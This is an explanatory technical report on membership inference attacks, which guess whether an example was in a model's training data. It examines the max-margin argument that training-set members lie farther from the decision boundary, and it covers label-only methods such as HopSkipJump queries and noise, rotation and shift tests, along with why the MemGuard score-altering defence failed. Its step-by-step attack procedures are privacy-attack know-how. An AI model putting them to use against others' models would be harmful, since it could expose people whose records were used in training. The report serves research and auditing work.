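# Robustness to input perturbation as a sign of training-set membership: the max-margin argument and its limits

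## Membership inference and how attacks are scored

A membership inference attack uses a trained machine-learning model's behaviour to guess whether a particular example, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a paragraph of text, was in the model's training data. An example that was in the training data is called a member, and any other example is a non-member. The attacker already has the example, so the attack can reveal only whether it is a member. One family of these attacks alters the example slightly and observes how the model's output changes.

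Membership inference attacks on genomic data date from the late 2000s. They used summary statistics about a pool of people to infer whether a certain person was in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. They had trained some of these classifiers through Google's and Amazon's commercial services on 10,000 records of retail purchases. The attack's median accuracy at telling members of the training set from non-members was 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

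Membership inference is usually a concern because of privacy. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug from their physical characteristics. Everyone in the training data has cancer, so an attacker who knows someone's characteristics and confirms that they were in the data learns that they have cancer, which the model's predictions alone would not reveal. Developers also run these attacks on their own models, where they know which examples were used in training, to measure how much the models leak. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as by far the most common form of privacy audit.

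More recently, writers, news publishers and picture agencies have wanted proof that a company trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an ordinary attack cannot provide it. A judge would need to know how often the attack accuses a developer who did not use the data. Measuring that rate requires models trained without the data, but outsiders do not know the rest of the training set and cannot afford the retraining. Zhang and colleagues do accept tests on data that the owner marked in advance. If a publisher puts a random identifier in an article, and the model later ranks it among the top k of N possible identifiers, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, report that attacks often flag non-members that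 closely resemble a member, which a defendant could use to challenge the evidence.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With full, or white-box, access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and internal activations. With score access, the attacker can only send inputs and receive answers with their probabilities. A label-only attack uses only the final answer, such as "cat" or a piece of generated text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) says that full access to commercial language-model services is rarely realistic, and that many of these services do not provide scores either. Full access may add little anyway. According to Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, score-based attacks do nearly as well because the model's final loss on an example is the best single predictor of membership.

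### Loss, confidence and overfitting

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number called the loss. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. If p is the probability of the correct class, the usual loss is −ln(p). A confidence of 0.99 in the correct class gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

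Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on some training examples. The loss on non-members falls only to the extent that they resemble members, so the model tends to end up with lower loss and higher confidence on members. A model has overfit when it performs much better on its training data than on unseen data from the same population.

Accuracy can greatly understate the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on unseen data. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. It got 99.94% of its training pictures and 93.63% of the unseen ones right, but its average loss was about 71 times as high on the unseen pictures (0.2272, compared with 0.0032 on the training pictures).

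These are averages. A model may have a very low loss on an easy picture it never trained on, and a high loss on a strange or mislabelled one even after training on it. Any attack based on loss alone therefore confounds membership with example difficulty, meaning how well a model would handle an example without having trained on it.

Overfitting is enough to make an attack possible, but it isn't necessary. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* with a rigged training procedure that taught the model secret responses to specially chosen queries. Anyone with the key could then determine membership almost perfectly, while the model still performed nearly as well on new data. The construction requires a dishonest developer, so it shows that such an attack is possible more than it describes ordinary models.

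### The gap attack and shadow models

The simplest attack of all comes from the same work by Yeom and colleagues, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues named it the gap attack. It calls every correctly classified example a member and every misclassified one a non-member. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

The attack is right about a member whenever the model classifies that member correctly, which happens at a rate equal to the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the model misclassifies it, which happens at a rate of one minus the test accuracy. The formula is the average of these two rates.

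Jebreel and Sánchez trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Its training accuracy was 96.75% and its test accuracy 69.30%, so the gap attack scores 0.5 + 0.2745/2, or about 63.7%. Their classifier of German traffic signs had accuracies of 99.30% and 98.69%, so the attack scores 50.3%, barely better than chance. The gap attack needs only one query, the predicted label and the correct label. A more sophisticated label-only attack has to beat it to show that it extracts any more information.

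An attacker who can see scores has more detailed information, but must decide how low a loss or how high a confidence should count as a sign of membership. Shokri and colleagues invented shadow models for this purpose. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains one or more shadow models on part of it, matching the target's training as closely as possible. Because the attacker knows exactly which examples each shadow model was trained on, they can record its outputs on members and non-members, learn a rule that separates the two groups, and apply that rule to the target. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate model to serve as the rule, but a simple cutoff can also work. Likelihood-ratio attacks, which take more compute, use shadow models to compare each example's score with the scores expected for that particular example.

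### Average accuracy and false accusations

Most attacks give each example a score and label it a member if the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The area under the curve (AUC) of true-positive rate against false-positive rate summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, equivalently defines it as the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

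Carlini and colleagues objected to judging attacks by AUC or average accuracy. They tested a plain loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but all of its advantage over guessing came from identifying non-members. It was always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable.

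They recommended reporting TPR at low FPR instead, which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. The loss threshold found 0% of members by that measure. Conversely, an attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC barely above 0.5, but it is still a serious breach for the people it identifies. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) makes a similar criticism of work on language models.

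Low false positive rates matter because members are usually rare among the people or texts an attacker might test. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, and an attack has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is 80%. But among these candidates, it flags 800 members and 19,800 of the 99,000 non-members, so about 96% of the candidates it flags are not members.

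The table applies the same arithmetic to two measured attacks. The first is the gap attack on the CIFAR-100 classifier above. The second is a likelihood-ratio attack that Jebreel and Sánchez ran on their CIFAR-10 classifier, where it found 10.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced set | Members accused | Non-members accused | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
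| Invented attack, TPR 80%, FPR 20% | 80% | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% |
| Gap attack, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 968 | 68,607 | 1.4% |
| Likelihood-ratio attack, CIFAR-10, FPR 0.1% | 55.1% | 103 | 99 | 51% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy makes by far the most believable accusations, and even so about half of them are wrong. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, had pressed this point early, with the case of an epidemic in which the members are the patients of one hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. They proposed reporting precision, the last column of the table, for a stated share of members p:

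precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

In practice an attacker may do worse than the formula suggests, because a real attacker cannot set the threshold on the target model's own members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for an FPR of 0.001% against CIFAR-10 models trained with stronger measures against overfitting. When they set the threshold on the target's members and non-members, precision was 100%. When they set it on shadow models instead, and 1% of candidates were members, precision fell to 66.5% on average and varied widely between target models.

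For some tasks, missing a member is worse than wrongly flagging a non-member. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that someone screening for copyrighted material may care most about missing almost nothing, and proposes measuring how many non-members an attack can rule out while still catching 99.9% of members.

No metric corrects for a test set whose members and non-members differ in ways other than membership. Researchers who study an already trained language model often use older texts as members and texts from after its training cutoff as non-members. An attack can then score well by detecting differences in date or topic. In simulations, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found that when members and non-members came from different distributions, attacks looked stronger than they were.

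In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) describe TPR at very low FPR as the consensus benchmark, but add further requirements. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, with 61 pairings of an attack and a dataset, and counted a pairing as reliable if at least 95% of accusations would be true when one candidate in ten is a member. Only 16 pairings passed, though some of the others could not be judged from the reported results. No attack was reliable while also needing little computation and working against an accurate model with little overfitting, and they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. The computation requirement makes sense for an outside attacker, but matters less for a developer who audits a model before release and has the resources to train the shadow models.

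### Perturbing the input

The attacks so far query the model on the example itself. Another approach is to perturb the example, by adding faint noise to a picture or swapping a word in a sentence, and compare the outputs before and after. Jayaraman and colleagues added random noise to an input 100 times and counted how often the loss went up. They reasoned that training leaves members near a local minimum of the loss, so almost any small change raises it, while for a non-member the loss is as likely to fall as to rise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used only the predicted label. They expected members to keep their labels under larger changes, on the max-margin argument that training examples lie farther from the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches. The first attack therefore treats sensitivity to noise as a sign of membership, while the second looks for resistance to it.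 They can both be right about the same picture, since the loss can rise from almost zero without the label changing. But calling members "robust" doesn't specify which way they should differ from non-members, so the rest of this report examines the direction of that difference across models and perturbations.

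## A linear classifier: what the max-margin argument shows

An example's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that moves it across the decision boundary and so alters its predicted class. Size means straight-line distance, so a change of 3 in one feature and 4 in another has size 5. If the max-margin argument is right, training-set members have larger boundary distances than non-members. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so we can calculate both the distance and how training affects it.

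### Distance and confidence

Logistic regression is the standard linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. It predicts the positive class when the score is positive. Its confidence in that class is σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A score of zero gives a confidence of 0.5, so the decision boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0.

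The score changes fastest in the direction of w. A step of length r straight against that direction lowers the score by r||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector. For a point with a positive score, the score therefore reaches zero after a step of length (w·x + b)/||w||. The inverse function σ⁻¹ turns a confidence back into a score, so

distance = (w·x + b)/||w|| = σ⁻¹(confidence)/||w||.

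If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then ||w|| = 5. The point (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and a confidence of 0.993. Its distance from the boundary is 1, and the nearest point on the boundary is (1.4, 0.2). The point (1.2, 0.6) has a score of 1, a confidence of 0.73 and a distance of 0.2.

Within one model, ||w|| is the same for every example, so distance and confidence rank examples in the same order. Choquette-Choo and colleagues built their label-only attack on this equivalence, since measuring the distances recovers the ranking without any scores. The distance can be estimated from how often the label stays the same under random noise. If every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, a linear classifier gives the same label with probability Φ(distance/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.5, the label stays the same 97.7% of the time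 at (2, 1) and 65.5% of the time at (1.2, 0.6).

The equivalence does not hold between models. Doubling w and b raises the confidence at (2, 1) from 0.993 to 0.99995 and at (1.2, 0.6) from 0.73 to 0.88, but it leaves the boundary and all the distances unchanged, so neither example becomes harder to push across the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also set the distance to zero for every misclassified example, so distance does not distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake, although the loss does.

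The formula applies to members and non-members alike, so any difference between them must come from how training determined w and b.

### A max-margin classifier in one dimension

A max-margin classifier places the boundary between the training classes as far as possible from the nearest training point. That distance is the margin, and the training points at exactly that distance are the support vectors. Suppose there is a single feature, with negative training points at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 4. The boundary is then at 0, midway between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1.

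No member lies between −1 and 1, so an attacker who knows how the classifier was built can be certain that an example at 0.3 is not a member. If it had been in the training data with a positive label, the boundary would have been at −0.35, midway between −1 and 0.3.

But a large distance can't establish membership, even though a small one can rule it out. A non-member at 6 has a distance of 6, while the four members have distances of 3, 1, 1 and 4, so any threshold low enough to catch a member also catches the non-member. The loss threshold that Carlini and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

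We can isolate the effect of membership by comparing each point's distance from the boundary with and without that point in the training data. A negative distance in the table means the point is on the wrong side.

| Point left out | Boundary without it | Its distance when trained on | Its distance when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

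Removing the point at 1 moves the boundary to 1.5, midway between −1 and 4, and the classifier then misclassifies the removed point. Removing the point at 4 doesn't move the boundary. In this example, the distance a support vector gains from membership is half the gap to the next point of its own class, so more isolated support vectors gain more. The gain is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for the point at 1 and 1 for the point at −1.

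Removing either the point at −3 or the point at 4 from the training set leaves the classifier unchanged, so no attack can detect the membership of either point from the model, even with full access to its parameters. Only the points nearest the boundary affect the classifier, but a rule that treats a large distance from the boundary as a sign of membership ranks them as the least likely members of the four.

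Linear regression, which predicts a number and so has no decision boundary, has a similar but less extreme pattern. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from a standard identity: an example's error when the model trains on it is (1 − h) times its error when the model does not. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fitted line toward itself. With h = 0.1, training on the example cuts its error by 10% and its squared error by 19%. For normally distributed data they find that the expected difference in squared error is approximately

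2ε²H/(n − p),

where ε is the example's deviation from the true relationship, H measures how unusual its features are, n is the number of training examples and p is the number of features. The most exposed examples are both unusual and badly fitted. An unusual example that lies almost exactly on the line is much safer, and everyone's exposure shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Why ordinary training tends toward a large margin

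Logistic regression minimizes a loss, usually by gradient descent, which takes each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Although this doesn't explicitly maximize the margin, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w converges to the max-margin direction from any starting point. Their theorem requires that some linear classifier gets every training example right, that the steps are small enough, and that the loss has an exponential tail, meaning that it falls off like e^(−score) for examples with high scores, as the logistic loss does.

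The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. Once the model classifies every example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit during training. Each example's influence on the weights is roughly e^(−score). In the one-dimensional example with w = 10 and b = 0, the points at −1 and 1 have scores of size 10 and the point at 4 has a score of 40, so its influence is about 10 trillion times weaker. In the limit, only the support vectors determine the direction of the weights, so leaving out the point at 4 doesn't change it.

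Convergence is very slow. After t steps the shortfall from the best margin is on the order of 1/log t, so each halving requires roughly squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t. A model can therefore reach a tiny training loss while its boundary is still some distance from the max-margin one, and in that case points such as the one at 4 do have some effect on the boundary.

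Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Its loss on unseen pictures rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They attribute the rising loss to growing weights, which make the remaining mistakes more confident. The loss gap between members and non-members, which a membership attack can use, can therefore widen a great deal while the classifier becomes more accurate.

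Some common departures from the theorem's conditions change the boundary that training converges to. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the optimizer Adam separated the training data but did not converge to the max-margin boundary, while gradient descent with momentum still did. A fixed penalty on large weights also generally rules out an exact max-margin solution. Learning the constant b in the usual way, as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, has the same effect because the implicit preference for small weights then applies to b as well. If b were learned this way in the one-dimensional example, leaving out the point at 1 would move the boundary to 1.0 instead of 1.5, so the missing point would sit exactly on it. Leaving out −3 or 4 would still change nothing.

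Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Many networks without constant terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For two classes coded as y = −1 and y = 1, Lyu and Li defined the normalized margin as

the smallest value of y × output over the training set, divided by ||θ||^L,

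where θ is the vector of all the weights. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches what mathematicians call a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin-maximization problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not attain it. For networks with the usual ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the proof covers only an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

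Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, if these networks are nearly homogeneous and separate the data strongly enough. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two other optimizers and defines the margin relative to a chosen measure of the weights' size.

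The KKT conditions extend the lesson of the one-dimensional example to networks. They express the trained weights as a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples, with a coefficient of zero for every example whose output exceeds the minimum margin. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, use this in an attack that requires full access to the model. They take a pool of candidates that contains at least part of the training set, solve for the coefficients that best reproduce the model's weights, and treat a large coefficient as evidence of membership. They expect members near the boundary to get large coefficients and, in theory, the rest to get zero. Consistent with this, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, found that in classifiers that flag harmful or distressed conversations, membership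 was easier to detect among examples near the boundary.

### A margin in the weights is not a distance between inputs

In a linear classifier, w is both the parameter vector and the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so dividing the score by ||w|| gives the distance to the boundary. In a network, the parameters and the gradient are different quantities. The normalized margin divides the output by the size of the weights, while the distance to the boundary depends on how steeply the output changes with the input. Suppose two examples both have an output of 1. If the output falls toward the boundary at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance for one and 10 for the other, their distances are 2 and 0.1.

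Lyu and Li note that the normalized margin, divided by a bound on the network's steepness, is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The true distance can be much larger, so raising the lower bound need not raise the distance. In their experiments, longer training noticeably increased robustness on both the training and the test images, so it is not clear that members benefited more.

Of two networks, the one with the larger normalized margin can even have the smaller boundary distance. Suppose there are 100 training points in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each of length 100. Two different two-layer ReLU networks can output exactly 1 on the positive points and −1 on the negative ones. The first adds up the training points, with a minus sign for the negative class, and measures how well an input aligns with that single direction. The second has a separate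 unit for each training point, with a threshold that makes the unit output zero on all the others.

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Normalized margin | Distance from a training point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 0.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| One unit per training point | 200 | 0.005 | more than 25 |

The sums of squares assume that each network balances its weights between the two layers, which makes the sum as small as possible without changing any output. The network with the shared direction has a normalized margin 500 times as large, yet its training points are less than half as far from the boundary. Its sum of squares is much smaller, but a small move along the shared direction brings every training point closer to the boundary.

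### Networks that end up close to their training points

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training leads to the less robust kind of network. They considered two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on m nearly perpendicular points of length √d in d dimensions. A network with one unit per point can keep every training point at a distance proportional to √d from the decision boundary. But when each class makes up a fixed share of the data, every KKT point has a single perturbation, of size proportional to √(d/m), that flips the predicted label of every training point when added or subtracted. If m is proportional to d, the size of this perturbation stays constant as d grows. The proof requires m to be roughly d or less, but in experiments with m far larger than d, the same perturbation still flipped almost all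 the labels.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for unseen data. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and the training set can be much larger than the number of dimensions. The trained networks classify new points well, but a single small perturbation, of size proportional to √(d/k), changes the classification of nearly all of them, even though robust networks exist for the same data. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that gradient descent also produces non-robust networks after a finite number of steps, so the problem does not depend on training for infinitely long.

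*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a favourable case, a proof by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a modified ReLU unit become robust on clustered data. The paper itself studies one of the simplest possible networks, with two ReLU units and training points at −1 and 1, and measures the margin as a distance in input space. Gradient descent does move the boundary to the ideal position at 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only as 1/ln t, the same slow rate as for linear classifiers.

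These results weaken the max-margin argument but don't refute it. "Non-robust" here means that points are closer to the boundary than they could be with some other network. Membership inference needs a comparison between training-set members and non-members under the same network, and neither Vardi and colleagues nor Frei and colleagues prove a result of that kind.

How well distance separates members from non-members depends on the data. In the network with one shared direction, the training points have a distance of 10, while a new point of the same length in a random direction typically has a distance of about 1. Distance therefore separates the two groups extremely well, even though a much more robust network exists. Suppose instead that the data form 100 tight clusters with perpendicular centres, and that the network sums the centres. A new point is then very close to the training points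 in its cluster, and both have a distance of about 10, so distance reveals almost nothing about membership.

Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a membership guarantee for data of the first kind. They assume a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point and training points so nearly perpendicular that their combined overlaps are small compared with a point's squared length. Then, with high probability, the network's output has exactly the same size m on every training point and is far smaller on a new point from the same distribution. The output is in effect a weighted sum of the input's overlaps with the training points. For a training point, that sum includes its large overlap with itself, whereas a new point has only small overlaps.

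This guarantee is much stronger than any in the one-dimensional example, because here every training point is a support vector and membership affects all of them. The attacker needs only the network's output and a rough value of m. If the attacker knows that at least one of a few candidates is a member, they can take m from the largest output among those candidates.

The guarantee requires many more dimensions than training points. For 20 training points, the theory suggests a minimum of about 400 dimensions. In simulations of this case, however, nearly all new points fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20 dimensions. All the networks in these simulations classified at least 85% of new points correctly, so the attack does not require a model that generalizes poorly. But the theorem concerns the size of the output, not the distance to the boundary, so it supports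 attacks that use confidence more directly than attacks that use robustness.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the link between confidence and distance to hold in deep networks, because earlier work suggested that such networks are nearly linear close to the data. If so, an example's distance is roughly the gap between its class's score and that of the nearest competing class, divided by how steeply that gap changes with the input. Both scores are taken before the network converts them into probabilities. The steepness is ||w|| everywhere in logistic regression, but in a deep network it can differ from one example to the next. Two examples with equal confidence may therefore have very different distances, and whether members have the larger ones has to be measured.

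## The 2020 label-only attacks on small image classifiers

In July 2020, two groups turned the max-margin argument into attacks that need only a model's predicted labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues asked whether such attacks could match the score-based attacks of the time. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, proposed a very similar attack for an attacker with less information and also measured how far members and non-members lay from the decision boundary. Both groups worked mainly with small image classifiers trained on 100 to 30,000 images.

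### Estimating robustness from labels

One label shows only which side of the boundary an input lies on, so estimating a distance takes many queries. For their most precise estimates both groups used HopSkipJump, an algorithm that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) to fool classifiers with small changes to a picture. It works as follows:

1. Mix random noise into the picture, in growing amounts, until the classifier gives a wrong label.
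2. Search the straight line between the noisy picture and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Make many tiny random changes to this point and record the label after each one. The average of the changes that give a wrong label, minus the average of those that give the right one, points roughly straight across the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction. If the label is right again after the step, halve the step until it is wrong.
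5. Go back to step 2 with the new point, and stop when the queries run out.

The linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, shows how the algorithm approaches the nearest boundary point. The example (2, 1) is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0), which is in the other class. The first search finds the boundary at (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the example. If step 3 finds the exact direction, the next round shortens this distance to 1.027 and the one after that to 1.009.

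The estimate can be too large but never too small, because it is the distance to an actual misclassified input and a closer one may exist. A network's boundary curves, and Chen and colleagues prove only that the algorithm, even with exact directions, approaches a stationary point, which may not be the nearest part of the boundary. The estimates also keep shrinking over thousands of queries. On CIFAR-10 test pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, the median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The algorithm makes 100√t random changes in round t, so the 2,500 queries that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used cover about ten rounds. Li and Zhang allowed 15,000 queries.

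Random noise gives a simpler estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to many copies of an example and counted how many kept the correct label. For records made up of yes-or-no features, they flipped each feature with a fixed probability instead. In a linear classifier, this count determines the distance, but the estimate is usable only if the noise is of a suitable strength. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an example at a distance of 2 keeps its label 99.997% of the time, so a few hundred copies would not distinguish it from an example at a distance of 3. Very strong noise changes the labels of members and non-members alike.

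Their third method queries the model with rotated or shifted copies of a picture. The rotation attack makes three queries, using the original and two copies turned by the same angle in opposite directions. The shift attack uses the original and every copy whose horizontal and vertical shifts add up to d pixels, which takes 4d + 1 queries. For d = 1, the copies are moved one pixel left, right, up and down. A small neural network then guesses membership from which of the model's answers were right and which were wrong.

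These attacks beat the gap attack for rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels, by 3 to 4 percentage points at best. Smaller changes rarely altered any label, while larger ones caused mistakes on both members and non-members. The attacks test a few fixed changes instead of searching for the smallest one that alters the label, so they do not measure boundary distance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried rotated and shifted copies partly because many developers train on them, and a model can overfit to the copies as well as to the original images.

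### Choosing a threshold

To infer membership from an estimated distance, the attacker needs a threshold above which the distance counts as a sign of membership. Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated a shadow model's members from its non-members, then used it on the target. They assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, has other data from the same population, and knows the correct label of each example. Using more than one shadow model made no significant difference.

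On CIFAR-100, this set-up gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The target and shadow models each needed 30,000 of the 60,000 available pictures, so each model's members were the other's non-members. The attacker therefore tuned the threshold on the same pictures later used to test the attack. The advantage is probably small for a single threshold, but a real attacker would not have those pictures divided between the two models in this way.

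To set a threshold without a shadow model, Li and Zhang generated 100 images of random pixels, which are certain to be non-members, and ran HopSkipJump on each. They used a percentile of the resulting distances as the threshold. Percentiles from the 30th to the 80th gave similar F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of members found. However, they tested this on the most overfitted model for each dataset, where the distances for members and non-members differed so much that many thresholds would have worked. There is also no obvious reason why random pixels should lie about as far from the decision boundary as an unseen photograph.

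### Label-only attacks matched score-based ones

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their attacks with a score attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues, which uses a neural network that takes the probabilities of all the classes as input. The test sets contained equal numbers of members and non-members. In the table, the distance attack uses HopSkipJump for the two image datasets. For the other datasets, it uses random noise with 10,000 queries per record.

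| Dataset | Training examples | Gap attack | Score attack | Distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 10,000 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 1,600 | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Texas (hospital records) | 10,000 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
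| Adult (census records) | 10,000 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The distance attack came within 4 points of the score attack on every dataset and beat it on MNIST and Purchase. We would expect this if distance and confidence carry much the same information in networks, as they do in a linear classifier. On Adult the distance attack did no better than the gap attack, but even the score attack beat the gap attack by only 1.2 points there.

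The rotation and shift attacks were weaker on these models, at 84.6% on CIFAR-100 and 53.9% on MNIST. A combined attack, which runs HopSkipJump on the shifted copies as well as the original, did best on both, at 89.2% and 58.7%. The combined attack used more information than the score attack, which used only the original picture. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a score attack on the same shifted copies to do about as well.

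They also report that their attacks found nearly all the members, so almost all the errors were false positives. On a balanced test set, the false positive rate is then about twice the error rate. The distance attack on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 88.0%, so it misclassified about 24% of non-members as members. The one on MNIST misclassified about 84%.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved precision by attacking only unusual examples. They used the shadow model's internal activations to find the 2% of examples with the fewest similar neighbours. This fits the one-dimensional case in the previous section, where being in the training set increased the distance to the decision boundary most for isolated support vectors.

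With about 2,500 queries per example, HopSkipJump did as well as an estimate made with full access to the model. Those queries would have cost about $0.25 at the prices of one commercial image-classification service. The combined attack needed about 12,500 queries. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise attack did better than HopSkipJump. Even with fewer than 100, at least one attack beat the gap attack by 4 points.

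HopSkipJump does poorly with few queries because its early distance estimates depend heavily on where the search starts. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. After 500 queries, one member appeared closer to the boundary than one non-member, with normalized distances of 0.426 and 0.570. After 1,000 queries the order had reversed, with distances of 0.490 for the member and 0.109 for the non-member.

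### Why hiding the scores did not protect the models

Some developers had tried to stop membership inference by altering the scores that a model returns. The best-known method, MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), relies on the attacker's own classifier being easy to fool. The defender trains a membership classifier like the one an attacker might use, and looks for small changes to the model's scores that would make this classifier no more accurate than chance. MemGuard then adds these changes with a probability set to limit the average distortion of the scores. To preserve the model's accuracy, it never changes which class has the highest score.

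Because of this guarantee to users, MemGuard does not affect label-only attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues implemented a stronger version that could change the scores arbitrarily as long as the label stayed the same. It reduced the score attack's accuracy to 50.0% on all six datasets in the table but did not change the accuracy of the label-only attacks. On one of Li and Zhang's CIFAR-10 models, MemGuard cut the AUC of a score attack from 0.866 to 0.515 and left their distance attack at 0.875.

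An accuracy of 50.0% should itself have raised suspicion. Anyone who can see the altered scores can tell which one is highest, and can therefore run the gap attack, which was right 83.5% of the time on CIFAR-100. The score attack failed because its designers had tuned it on undefended models and not adapted it to MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a check, because a defence that pushes a score attack's accuracy well below the gap attack's has hidden the evidence of membership without removing it.

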